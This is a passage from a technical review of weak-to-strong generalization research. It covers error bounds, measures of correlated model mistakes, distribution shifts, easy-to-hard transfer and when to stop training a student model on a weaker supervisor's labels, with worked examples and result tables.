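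Lang and colleagues also did not test full fine-tuning. Their theorems can apply to it because they do not require fixed features, but both conditions become harder to satisfy or check. Expansion must hold for every relevant set of correct answers that an available student could produce, and full fine-tuning makes many more such sets possible. The sample needed to estimate expansion reliably also grows with the complexity of the student's set of functions, so reliable estimation is impractical for a network with billions of weights. The heuristic of retraining several times would still be feasible.

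Robustness may also decline during training. SentenceBERT's training gives sentences with similar meanings similar features, and freezing those features keeps them similar. Under full fine-tuning, if the student learns the supervisor's rule, training may push the features of a review containing "incredible" away from those of a paraphrase without it.

Burns and colleagues tried to encourage something like robustness directly by having the strong model rephrase each input and adding a penalty for different predictions on the two versions. This did not improve results on the language datasets they tried. Their students may already have been consistent, or the correctly and wrongly labelled inputs may not have been close enough for consistency to help. A good first test of the theory, and a fairly easy one, would be to measure how often a fully fine-tuned student changes its answer between paraphrases.

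### A floor on the student's error

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* that plain fine-tuning on weak labels passes the supervisor's bias on to the strong model, however many labels there are.

They model the pretrained strong model as a mixture of concepts, such as different personas, each with its own linear function. The supervisor has the right concept but represents it imperfectly. Its labels may have extra random noise, or its function may have the wrong coefficients. The student minimizes squared error on the weak labels plus a penalty of strength *η* for moving away from the pretrained model. The penalty reflects how little fine-tuning usually changes a model.

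When the supervisor's coefficients are wrong, the student's expected error is at least

(B_w + η²B_s + ηT) / (1 + η)²

Here *B_w* is the supervisor's squared bias, *B_s* is the pretrained model's, and *T* is a term that is never negative. This floor does not depend on the number of labels, so more data cannot bring the error below it. With no penalty, the floor is the supervisor's squared bias. If the supervisor's errors are only random noise, an unpenalized student has no bias but needs more data than it would with true labels.

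The theorem keeps the student's error above zero, but **it doesn't rule out a gain**, so it doesn't contradict the theories that predict one. Suppose we measure error as the squared distance between coefficient vectors, and the pretrained model is an equal mixture of two concepts, each with a coefficient vector of length 1. Its squared bias is 0.5. Let the supervisor's vector also have length 1 and an overlap of 0.8 with the target, which makes its squared bias 0.4. With *η* = 1, the student ends up halfway between the pretrained model and the supervisor, and its error is 0.275. This is lower than the error of either one because their biases point in different directions.

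The experiments by Somerstep and colleagues also use a stricter test of success, which requires the student to beat the same strong model without any weak training. Burns and colleagues mainly compared the student with its supervisor. If a supervisor scores 40%, the strong model without weak training 75% and the trained student 60%, the student beats its supervisor by 20 points, but the training has lowered its score by 15.

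Their strong models were GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. In one task, small models such as Falcon-7B and Llama-2-7B answered questions in the style of a pirate, often incorrectly. Fine-tuning on these answers taught the strong models the style but made the content of their answers substantially worse, especially when the supervisor was poor. In mathematics, fine-tuning never improved GPT-3.5-Turbo with any of three supervisors, and it often made the model much worse.

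An alternative method worked better. The strong model was given some weakly labelled examples in its prompt, wrote new answers to the other questions, and was then fine-tuned on those answers. In the pirate task, this kept the content scores close to or above the untrained model's. It also improved GPT-3.5-Turbo's performance in mathematics, although the gains for GPT-4o-mini were small.

These experiments show that weak labels can damage a capable model, but they do not directly test the OpenAI results. The strong models had already been through chat training and could do much of the task unaided, whereas the OpenAI team used models with only pretraining. The weak labels were whole written answers, which teach a student much more about the supervisor's habits than yes-or-no labels do. Somerstep and colleagues also had no access to the models' weights, so their results may not apply to full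 fine-tuning.

Goel and colleagues saw similar damage on yes/no tasks. They first included three more supervisors that were less accurate than the student was at the start. Training on these supervisors' labels made the student worse on some tasks, and the team removed them from the analysis. With the remaining supervisors, average student accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5% after weak training, compared with 79.2% for the supervisors. The student therefore passed both tests of success, but only with supervisors that were, on average, more accurate than it was before weak training.

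### Measuring whether models make the same mistakes

To study how shared mistakes affect the gain, Goel and colleagues needed a measure that separates them from the agreement that any two accurate models would have. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each sampled its answer from its own predicted probabilities. Expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. For two models that are each 80% accurate on yes/no questions, it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If their observed agreement is 0.84, *κ* is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A *κ* of 0 means their errors overlap no more than chance would predict.

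CAPA improves on an older measure, error consistency, in two ways. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it accounts for the models' confidence. The first improvement has no effect on yes/no questions, which have only one wrong answer.

This is the similarity measure that correlated negatively with the gain, as described earlier. Goel and colleagues measure the gain from the student's own starting accuracy, not from the supervisor's. The correlation of −0.85 is therefore hard to interpret, because a student that starts well below its supervisor has more to learn from it. In the weaker correlation, which controls for the accuracy gap, similarity explained only about 12% of the remaining variation.

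Even this figure may be less certain than it looks. Similarity depended mostly on the task and varied little between pairs of models on the same task, so the 180 training runs contain little more information about similarity than 15 separate tasks would. The link between similarity and smaller gains is plausible and fits the theory, but it needs testing on more tasks. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown it to be causal.

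They also used *κ* to show that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They sorted the 130 models into five groups by accuracy on two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds the same trend with a simpler measure, how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. More accurate models agreed more often, especially when paired with another accurate model. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

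The evidence from 2026 is less conclusive so far. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. All four models got the same six questions wrong, and the wrong answers they shared tended to be confident. But the sample is very small, and at least one comparison was not statistically significant.

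Models can also share wrong answers because of the questions. If one wrong option is much more plausible than the others, even independent models will often choose it, but CAPA assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by using the other models in the sample to estimate how often wrong answers to each question coincide. Without such a correction, some of the apparent similarity between models on multiple-choice benchmarks may come from the benchmark's questions.

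Goel and colleagues also measured the trend by comparing models of similar accuracy, but in weak-to-strong training the supervisor and student differ in accuracy by design. Strong models could become more like one another without becoming more like the weak models that supervise them.

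## Identically distributed data and shifts between training stages

The i.i.d. assumption covers the inputs used to train the supervisor, the inputs the supervisor labels for the student, and the inputs used to test the student. Some theorems depend on this assumption more than others.

### Where the theorems need a single distribution

The misfit theorem of Charikar and colleagues assumes nothing about the supervisor, so it holds whatever data the supervisor was trained on. But the labelled inputs and the test inputs must come from the same distribution, because the misfit and both errors in the theorem are all averages over the same inputs.

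Suppose there are two kinds of input, A and B, and the true answer is always 0. The supervisor answers 2 on A and 0 on B, and the student must give the same answer to every input. If half of the labelled inputs are A, the student learns to answer 1. On a test with the same mix, the supervisor's squared error is 2, the misfit is 1 and the student's error is 1, as the theorem predicts. If only 10% of the test inputs are A, the supervisor's error falls to 0.4 but the student's is still 1. The set of functions the student can learn is convex and contains the target, so the theorem's prediction fails only because the mix changed.

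A weaker guarantee holds under moderate shifts. If no kind of input is more than *r* times as common in the test as among the labelled inputs, the student's test error is at most *r* times its error on the labelled distribution. If the test contains inputs unlike anything the supervisor labelled, no finite *r* exists and the guarantee does not apply.

Theories that follow training step by step need more assumptions. Yao and colleagues assume that every step uses a fresh input from one fixed Gaussian distribution, labelled by a supervisor that never changes.

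### How the standard experiments secure it

Burns and colleagues constructed the three samples to be alike. Keeping related items in the same half of a dataset matters because a supervisor trained on one question about a passage might label another question about that passage unusually well.

They also balanced the classes by turning each multiple-choice question into yes/no items with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Where one class still made up more than 55% of a dataset, they randomly dropped items from that class until the two were equal. They balanced the test sets too, so the share of "yes" answers didn't change between stages. For chess, they drew 50,000 random puzzles for the supervisor and another 50,000 for the student, and tested on 5,000.

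### What breaks it in use

A person supervising a more capable model has much less control over how the data are distributed. They understand only some of the tasks, and they may have learned from a different mix of cases, as when a doctor moves to a hospital with different patients. Users will also give the trained model inputs that nobody anticipated.

Reinforcement learning adds another problem, because the student writes the responses that the supervisor scores. Earlier scores change the student, which changes the distribution of the responses it writes later. The supervisor's inputs are therefore neither independent nor identically distributed.

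The choice of prompts still matters when a student model learns from its own outputs. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a teacher model gave student models feedback on their own answers to mathematics problems. Students trained only on very easy or very hard problems generally did worse than those trained on a varied mixture.

### Supervisors on unfamiliar data

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained supervisors on one kind of data and used them to label another kind. The student was trained and tested on inputs of the second kind, so the shift affected only the supervisor.

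A repeat of the OpenAI experiment with AlexNet and a DINO probe gave a PGR of 0.74 on ordinary photographs. On images corrupted with effects such as blur, noise and fog, PGR was negative for 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption, averaged over two ways of preparing the supervisor.

Most of these negative values are tiny, so the gain is better described as vanishing than as reversing. With Gaussian noise and the original AlexNet, PGR was −0.01, a loss of about a third of a percentage point. The worst result, with glass blur, was −0.09, a loss of about two points.

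The corruption also reduced the supervisor's accuracy, from 56% on ordinary photographs to 5% with Gaussian noise. Jeon and colleagues had no equally inaccurate supervisor on ordinary photographs for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from unfamiliarity and how much from having so few correct labels.

The student's training and test images had the same distribution, so the mismatch in the A and B example didn't cause these failures. A lack of realizability is a more likely cause, since even a probe trained on true labels reached only 31% accuracy with glass blur.

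The next experiments used shifts that occur in practice. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with ImageNet as the comparison without a shift.

| Dataset | What changed for the supervisor | Supervisor | Ordinary student | Student with RAVEN | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (wildlife photographs) | Camera location | 43.8 | 46.8 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue scans) | Hospital | 66.9 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
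| FMoW (satellite images) | Time | 26.2 | 25.7 | 29.5 | 59.7 |
| ImageNet | Nothing | 54.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 74.5 |

The ordinary student's PGR averaged only 0.02 on the three shifted datasets, compared with 0.61 on ImageNet.

RAVEN, the proposed remedy, uses several supervisors that differ only in their random starting weights. Their accuracy is similar on familiar data but varies much more on unfamiliar data. The student first trains on inputs where all the supervisors agree. It then trains on all inputs, using a weighted average of the supervisors' predictions as the label. Training adjusts the averaging weights along with the student, giving more weight to supervisors whose predictions better match the student's.

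The method could fail if the student favoured whichever supervisor shared its early mistakes, so training starts with cases where the supervisors agree. In most runs, the most accurate supervisor received the largest weight, although the method had no access to true labels.

With three supervisors, RAVEN raised the average PGR on the shifted datasets to 0.16. A plain average of the same supervisors reached 0.10, so more than half of the improvement came from using several supervisors. Even with RAVEN, the students remained far below their ceilings.

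Shifts did less damage in language tasks. When a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised one with 7 billion on Amazon reviews, PGR was 0.53 for familiar reviewers and 0.30 for unfamiliar ones. RAVEN raised the PGR for unfamiliar reviewers to 0.86. When supervisors labelled responses for harmlessness, PGR was 0.22 if they had learned to judge helpfulness and 0.23 if they had learned from harmlessness data. But Jeon and colleagues point out that the runs with a shift used more data to train the student, three times as much in the harmlessness comparison, so the shift itself may do more harm than these figures indicate.

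These results don't establish what would happen under full fine-tuning, because the paper describes classification students as linear heads on frozen models, and the preference experiments used LoRA.

### Groups in different proportions

The three samples can also contain the same kinds of input in different proportions. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* studies this in data where an irrelevant feature usually accompanies the right answer. For example, photographs usually show cows in pastures and camels in deserts. The exceptions, such as a cow in a desert, make up the minority group.

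Let *η₁* be the minority's share of the supervisor's training data, *η₂* its share of the data the supervisor labels, and *η₃* its share of the test data. In the paper's theory, both models are linear regressions on frozen features that can express the true answer exactly. The supervisor makes mistakes only because its training labels are noisy and limited in number. If there are plenty of weak labels and the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways, their errors are proportional to

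supervisor: p + (η₃ − η₁)² m

student: 1 + (η₂ − η₁)² m

Here *p* is one plus the number of features the supervisor uses to represent the group, and *m* measures how clearly those features separate the two groups.

A regression is most reliable near the average of its training data, and the student's formula reflects this. The student cannot reproduce how the supervisor's answers vary with the group, so it learns the supervisor's behaviour at the average mix of the labelled data. This behaviour is less reliable the further that mix is from the one the supervisor trained on.

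The supervisor's error is 3.5 in these units when *p* is 3, *m* is 50, the minority makes up 40% of the supervisor's training data, and the test is balanced.

| Minority share of the labelled data | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, as in the supervisor's training data | 1 | 2.5 |
| 50%, as in the test | 1.5 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.5 | −2 |

With a share of 10%, the student performs worse than its supervisor no matter how many weak labels it gets. The best share is the one in the supervisor's training data, even though the test data has a different mix. When the two models represent the groups in similar ways, the gain is smaller and the best share can differ from the supervisor's.

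The experiments used four image datasets: birds on land or water, faces that vary in age and gender, objects on different backgrounds, and cats and dogs indoors or outdoors. Five pretrained vision models formed ten supervisor-student pairs. All the test sets were balanced.

When the supervisor had trained on balanced data, adding minority examples to the data it labelled for the student increased the gain in average accuracy in 36 of 40 combinations of dataset and model pair. When the supervisor had trained on the original data, where the minority share was 5% or less, balancing the labelled data reduced the gain in 32 of 40. So collecting a more representative set of inputs for the student can reduce the gain if the supervisor has not learned from a similar set.

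The paper's remedy is to train the student a second time, using only the weakly labelled examples it is most confident about and a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with a label less heavily. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4% to 12%, depending on the dataset. When the supervisor's training data is imbalanced and the weakly labelled data is balanced, the selection removes mostly minority examples, which makes the proportions in the two datasets more similar.

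The pretrained layers stayed frozen, and only the classification heads were trained. Full fine-tuning could make the student represent groups more like its supervisor does, which in this theory shrinks the weak-to-strong gain. The theory also has the supervisor's error fall to zero as correctly labelled data grows, so it doesn't cover supervisors that would stay biased with any amount of training data.

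### From easy cases to hard ones

If people can label only easy cases, a student may not be given hard ones until after training. Burns and colleagues studied this using correct labels, so any failure had to come from the choice of training examples.

The chess puzzles have Elo ratings, which reflect how often human players solve them. The team fine-tuned models on puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1300, then compared them with the same models before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models did better on the whole test set, and the improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher. But on puzzles rated 2000 and above they did no better than before, or slightly worse, which an average over all puzzles would have hidden.

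For a subset of the language tasks, the team defined an example's difficulty by the smallest model that reliably got it right. When the number of training examples was held constant, including harder ones generally raised accuracy, though large models trained only on easy examples often did well.

Results from 2024 were more encouraging. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports that training on easy data closed 70% to 100% of the gap on hard test questions between no training and training on hard data. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports less transfer in a fine-tuned mathematical model, where training carried over imperfectly from easy problems to hard ones and from hard to easy.

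Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure difficulty. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated it from the results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks. They used a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^{−(ability − difficulty)})

They then sorted each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Transfer was best between neighbouring groups and weakened as the gap in difficulty grew. When the gap was large, fine-tuning sometimes made a model perform worse than it had before.

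These difficulty scores were only weakly related to human measures such as school grade. A training set that people consider easy may therefore include many questions that models find hard, which could explain some of the earlier success. Kordi and colleagues argue against using human measures for this reason. But in human oversight, the labels people can provide depend on what they find easy, so the more optimistic results may still be relevant.

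How well a model does on problems harder than those it trained on also depends on the training method. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), Qwen models were trained only on simpler planning problems. Every method improved their results on harder problems except plain supervised fine-tuning, the usual method in weak-to-strong experiments. The best method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own answers to the same question.

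Reinforcement learning doesn't remove the problem. *SkillFactory* (2025) trained models on arithmetic puzzles with three numbers and tested them on puzzles with four to six. Its best method, which prepared the model with examples built from the model's own outputs before reinforcement learning, reached only 25% accuracy. *POPE* (2026) used hard problems that the original model had failed in all 128 attempts. Training on these problems alone continued to help, but adding easy problems to the training set made progress on the hard ones level off.

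These experiments could measure success on hard problems because the researchers had the answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the main difficulty in relying on such transfer is that good results on tasks people can check are weak evidence of good results on tasks they can't, and confirming the transfer would require a way to evaluate those tasks too.

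## Training duration and gains that fade

The misfit theorems of Charikar and colleagues and of Mulgund and Pabbaraju apply to a student that has reached, or nearly reached, the minimum of its training loss. In practice, training stops earlier, and when it stops can determine whether the student outperforms its supervisor. The student's accuracy on true labels can rise above the supervisor's and then fall back towards it, even as the student fits the weak labels more closely.

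### Overfitting without repetition

Overfitting usually requires a model to see the same examples repeatedly. It can then memorise their labels, including the wrong ones, without improving its answers to new questions. During a single pass over the data, every example is new, so memorising earlier ones doesn't help with later ones.

Burns and colleagues point out that a weakly supervised student can also overfit without seeing any example twice. If the supervisor's errors follow a pattern, each new batch contains more of the same mistakes, and the student can learn the pattern from them. Its accuracy on unseen weak labels then keeps rising while its accuracy on true labels falls.

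Accuracy can rise before it falls only if the student learns the right answers faster than the mistakes. This is plausible for a pretrained model, which may already represent the task well but have no existing feature for a smaller model's errors.

### A student with two learning rates

A linear model with two uncorrelated features, each with variance 1, is enough to produce this pattern. The true answer depends only on one feature, the signal, with a coefficient of 1. The supervisor has this coefficient right but also gives the other feature a coefficient of 0.5, so its average squared error is 0.5² = 0.25.

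The student starts with both coefficients at 0 and learns from the supervisor's labels by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Each coefficient approaches the supervisor's value exponentially. The student learns a feature ten times as fast if its representation gives that feature ten times the variance. Suppose it learns the signal at rate 1 and the supervisor's error at rate 0.1. After training for time *t*, its coefficients are 1 − e^{−t} and 0.5(1 − e^{−0.1t}), so

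student's error = e^{−2t} + 0.25(1 − e^{−0.1t})²

The first term is the part of the signal that the student has not learned yet, and the second is the part of the supervisor's error that it has learned. If we swap the rates, the student's error becomes e^{−0.2t} + 0.25(1 − e^{−t})².

| Training time | Student's error, signal learned faster | Misfit, signal learned faster | Student's error, rates swapped |
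|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.034 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 0.23 | 0.0006 | 0.25 |
| No limit | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

When the student learns the signal faster, it overtakes its supervisor at about *t* = 0.7. Its error is lowest at about *t* = 2.7, when it is less than a tenth of the supervisor's. By *t* = 30, the student has lost nearly all the gain. The misfit falls the whole time, so the training loss does not show that the student is getting worse.

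With the rates swapped, the student's error falls steadily towards 0.25 but never goes below it, so stopping early doesn't help, even though the supervisor, the labels and the student's set of functions are the same as before. If the student learns both features at rate 1, there is still a short period when stopping helps, with the error falling as low as 0.20.

The example also shows that the misfit theorem depends on finishing training. At *t* = 1, the gain is 0.11 and the misfit is 0.34, so the gain is smaller than the theorem's minimum gain. At the end of training, the theorem holds, but the gain and the misfit are both zero.

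A linear model learns each pattern in the data at a fixed rate. Under full fine-tuning these rates can change, because training on the supervisor's consistent mistakes can make the features that express those mistakes more prominent. The student might then learn the mistakes faster as training goes on, which would shorten the time before its gains fade.

### Rise and fall in language models

Burns and colleagues tracked accuracy on true labels during training. On the reward-modelling task, where students made a single pass over the data, accuracy typically rose throughout if the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor, but if the student was much larger, accuracy often rose at first and then started to fall well before the end of the pass.

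Stopping at the student's best point in training, as judged by true labels, avoided this decline and raised PGR by about 0.05 on reward modelling and about 0.15 on the language tasks, compared with training to the end. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy on held-out weak labels was highest gave a PGR about 0.10 lower than true-label stopping, so it achieved only about a third of the possible gain. For large differences in model size, this gap was about 0.15, and the auxiliary confidence loss reduced it to about 0.05.

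These figures may be slightly too high. The highest point on a noisy curve is partly luck, as the team acknowledges.

Stopping at the right time also adds to the benefit of other methods. On reward modelling, ordinary training usually gave a PGR of about 0.1. Training first on the text of the responses, then using true labels to choose when to stop, raised it to between 0.3 and 0.4.

The decline is worst for large students, even though they repeat fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than small students do. Both can be true because a large student has more of a gain to lose, and can lose part of it while still repeating fewer of those mistakes.

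### Training curves for different kinds of error

The experiments with artificial errors, in which PGR varied between equally accurate sets of labels, also show how the timing varies. Burns and colleagues plotted student-supervisor agreement during training on three datasets.

When a real weak model supplied the labels, the student often generalized well at first and then learned the supervisor's errors. It overfit much sooner when the errors were on the longest prompts. When the errors were random, its generalization often improved throughout training.

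The two-rate model reproduces all three patterns if the rate for the supervisor's error is low when the supervisor is a real weak model, high when the errors are on long prompts, and zero when the errors are random. When the rate is zero, the student's error is e^{−2t}, which never rises, so there is no reason to stop early.

### Random-feature students

The two-rate model is a simplified version of the theory in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). The supervisor and student in that paper are both random-feature networks, so training adjusts only the last layer. The student has many more hidden units than the supervisor. Neither is pretrained, which shows that a gain doesn't require a model like GPT-4.

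The student trains on the whole population of inputs, as if it had unlimited weak labels. Since it is large enough to copy the supervisor exactly, it can outperform the supervisor only by stopping early, after it has learned the directions that its features represent strongly and before it has learned the supervisor's errors in the weaker ones. If the errors are spread over thousands of weak directions and the student learns all of these directions at the same rate, the formula for its error is the same as in the example with one weak direction.

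Medvedev and colleagues also prove a limit on how much such a student can gain. The limit assumes that multiplying all the supervisor's predictions by the same number can't reduce its error. The supervisor in the two-rate example doesn't meet this condition, because multiplying its predictions by 0.8 reduces its error from 0.25 to 0.20.

Penalizing large weights is an alternative to early stopping, since it also holds back the weakly represented directions most. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* (2026) studies random-feature models with this penalty and finds that weak-to-strong training can improve the scaling law of the test error, so the advantage over the supervisor can be substantial. In the two-rate example, however, the best penalty gives an error of about 0.055, three times the error at the best stopping time.

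Theories in which features move give less clear support for early stopping. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* presents its result that the student retains features for other tasks as a justification for stopping early. But the theorem describes the student only at the chosen end point and doesn't show that further training would damage those features. The pretraining theory of Yao and colleagues predicts that the student improves and then levels off without later declining.

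### Scarce and abundant data

Oh and colleagues find that the amount of data determines whether training to the end helps or harms. The linear supervisor in their model can use only the easy signals in an input, but the student can also learn the hard ones.

When data is scarce, the student fits the weak labels mostly by memorising the noise in each example. Whether it also learns the hard signals depends on the quantity

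R = n p² ν⁴ / (σ⁴ d)

Here *n* is the number of weak labels, *p* the share of inputs with both kinds of signal, *ν* the strength of the hard signal, *σ* the strength of the noise and *d* the dimension of each patch. If *R* is above a certain constant, the fully trained student has very low error, even though it has fitted every wrong label. If *R* is below another constant, the student's error is at least 0.12 times the share of inputs with only hard signals. The theorem doesn't specify the two constants.

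With abundant data, the student learns both kinds of signal before it memorises much noise. Oh and colleagues prove that at some point in this early phase the student gives the true answer for every training input, including those with wrong labels, and has very low error on new inputs.

They simulated both cases with 2,000 dimensions. In their data, 40% of the inputs had only easy signals, 30% only hard signals and 30% both. The supervisor was 85.1% accurate, about what we would expect if it guessed on the inputs with only hard signals and got everything else right.

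| Weak labels | R | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.5 | The student fits every label but does no better than its supervisor |
| 2,000 | 13.5 | The student fits the labels and ends up better than its supervisor |
| 20,000 | 135 | The student is almost perfect early on, then gets worse as it fits the wrong labels |

Oh and colleagues show the decline in the last case only in simulations and leave its proof as an open problem. In their experiments, accuracy often fell to the supervisor's level or lower and then stayed there.

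Their explanation depends on how the training loss weights examples. With the logistic loss, an example's influence on the student is 1/(1 + e^m), where *m* measures how strongly the student predicts the example's label. At the start of training, *m* is about 0, so every example has an influence of about 0.5. If 85% of the labels are correct, their combined influence is almost six times that of the wrong ones.

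Now suppose the student has learned the task and favours the true answer with *m* = 4, or about 98% confidence. A correctly labelled example then has a pull of 0.018, while a wrongly labelled one, with *m* = −4, has a pull of 0.982. In total, the 15% of labels that are wrong now pull almost ten times as hard as the 85% that are correct. Training therefore concentrates more on the supervisor's mistakes as the student gets better at the task.

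This mechanism could contribute to the decline in language models, but the simulation differs from the OpenAI experiments in the number of passes over the data. The student with 20,000 labels trained for 10,000 passes over the same examples, so memorisation had far more opportunity to cause harm than it does in one pass.

Oh and colleagues also tested their theory on a modified version of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to make them hard to see, surrounded each digit with noise, and paired digits that were both odd or both even. The task was to classify each pair as odd or even. All students trained for 300 passes over the data. With 500 weak labels, the student was 1.4 points less accurate than its supervisor. It was 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000 labels, but only 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. This pattern matches the theory, but results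 varied by one to four points between runs, so the differences are not very reliable.

### Random labels in deep image networks

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) found in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* that stopping early often doesn't help large, deep networks when the label errors are random. This suggests that students don't get worse simply because they fit wrong labels, since stopping early should then help with any kind of label error.

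In one experiment, image networks trained on 2,800 cats, 2,800 dogs and 1,400 cars. The cats and dogs had correct labels, but each car had a random label of "cat" or "dog". Small networks, shallow networks and models with fixed features eventually became less accurate on 2,000 new cats and dogs as they fitted the random labels, but larger and deeper networks did not. The larger and deeper networks had their best test results after they had fitted the label of every car, and stopping early gave no visible benefit. The result was similar when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of cars, and when the networks trained with other common methods.

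Boncoraglio and Zdeborová then analysed a simpler model that behaves in the same way. A share *ε* of its training labels is random and the rest follow a linear rule. The model makes predictions by comparing a new input with the training inputs, using a fixed similarity function. This function has a linear part of strength *μ₁*, which can learn the rule, and a nonlinear part of strength *μ₂*, which can fit individual labels. Stopping early helps only if

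μ₁/μ₂ > 1 / √(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

For 20% random labels, the threshold is about 0.83. Below it, the nonlinear part is strong enough to fit the random labels with little effect on other inputs, and the test error falls until the end of training. The threshold does not depend on the amount of data. Even above it, the benefit of stopping early was only a few tenths of a percentage point in much of the plotted case. The analysis leaves open how a deep network might come to have a similarly favourable representation.

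Despite these results, early stopping may still be necessary in weak-to-strong training, because systematic errors are likely to behave differently from random ones. A random label on one picture carries no information about the next picture, so a large network can memorise it in isolation. But if a supervisor mislabels a whole type of input, the network can usually fit those labels most easily by changing its answer for the whole type, including test inputs. During a single pass through the data, memorising individual examples also doesn't improve the fit to the next batch, so only learning general patterns can help.

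Boncoraglio and Zdeborová tested only random errors, so this difference is an inference. The OpenAI training curves support it, since students often kept improving when the errors were random but began to overfit when the errors came from a real weak model.

### Better labels instead of shorter training

Reducing the supervisor's errors also protects the student. In the two-rate example, the error at the end of training is the square of the supervisor's wrong coefficient, so reducing that coefficient from 0.5 to 0.2 would lower the final error from 0.25 to 0.04, however long training lasted.

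Shi and colleagues improved the labels for mathematics problems in two stages. First, the supervisor answered each question ten times, and its most common answer became the label. The student trained only on questions where enough of the ten answers agreed. The trained student then answered the discarded questions in the same way, and the researchers added its consistent answers to the training set. They then restarted training from the original strong model, using the combined set.

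The supervisors had 7 or 8 billion parameters. GSM8K contains school-level problems, and MATH contains harder ones.

| Student and benchmark | PGR, ordinary training | PGR, filtered labels | PGR, both stages | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 0.07 | 0.99 | 1.21 | 81.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 0.36 | 1.13 | 1.21 | 35.2% |
| Deepseek 67B, GSM8K | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 72.9% |
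| Deepseek 67B, MATH | 0.66 | 1.20 | 1.27 | 21.8% |

A PGR above 1 means the student did better than the same model trained on the true labels. The largest PGR increase in the table, for Llama 3 on GSM8K, corresponds to an accuracy gain of only 6.3 points, from 75.2% to 81.5%. PGR rose so much because the ceiling was less than six points above the supervisor.

The second stage helped because strict filtering removed the hard questions. As Shi and colleagues raised the required level of agreement, the average difficulty of the remaining MATH questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale, and the share about counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. Student performance first improved with stricter filtering, then got worse.

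The final figures are the best from several filtering thresholds. Someone without true labels would have to choose a threshold some other way and might not do as well. Agreement between repeated answers also can't detect a mistake that the supervisor makes every time, which is the kind a student learns most easily. To avoid relying on a model's outputs alone, *Trust Functions* trains a small network to predict from internal activations whether a weak label is correct.

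### Stopping without true labels

The best stopping time in the OpenAI experiments was found using the true test labels. Those labels don't exist in the situation the experiments are meant to represent, and if they did, it would usually make more sense to train on them.

With only 100 true labels, the standard error of an accuracy of 70% is about 4.6 points, which could easily hide a decline of a few points. Reducing it to one point takes about 2,100 labels. Comparing two versions of a student on the same questions is more precise, but people may be able to label only the easier questions, and the best stopping time could be different for those.

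Weak-label stopping, which the OpenAI team used for its main language results, ends training when accuracy on held-out weak labels stops improving, so it needs no true labels. This can detect when a student has started to memorise individual examples, but not when it is learning the supervisor's systematic errors, because the held-out labels contain the same errors. In the two-rate example, the student's fit to held-out weak labels improves forever, so this rule would never stop training.

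A more promising rule might be to stop when the weak-label loss changes from falling quickly to falling slowly. In the two-rate example, the loss is e^{−2t} + 0.25e^{−0.2t}. The first term, which decays faster, is almost zero by *t* = 2.7, which is also the best time to stop.

But the same loss curve can come from a very different situation. Suppose the supervisor's coefficients are still 1 and 0.5, but now the slowly learned feature is the true signal and the quickly learned one is the error. The student sees the same labels and has the same loss at every moment. Its true error is now

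(1 − e^{−t})² + 0.25e^{−0.2t}

At *t* = 2.7 the student's error is 1.02, slightly worse than the supervisor's error of 1 and about four times the student's error before training. A rule based only on the weak-label loss cannot distinguish these two cases, so using one requires assuming that the student learns the truth before it learns the errors.

The theories don't remove the need for this kind of assumption. In Oh and colleagues' theorem, the early stopping time depends on how common and how strong the easy signals are, and nobody knows either for a language task. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová note that finding the best time in practice would require validation data. For a weakly supervised student, that data would need labels free of the supervisor's systematic errors.

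## The auxiliary confidence loss

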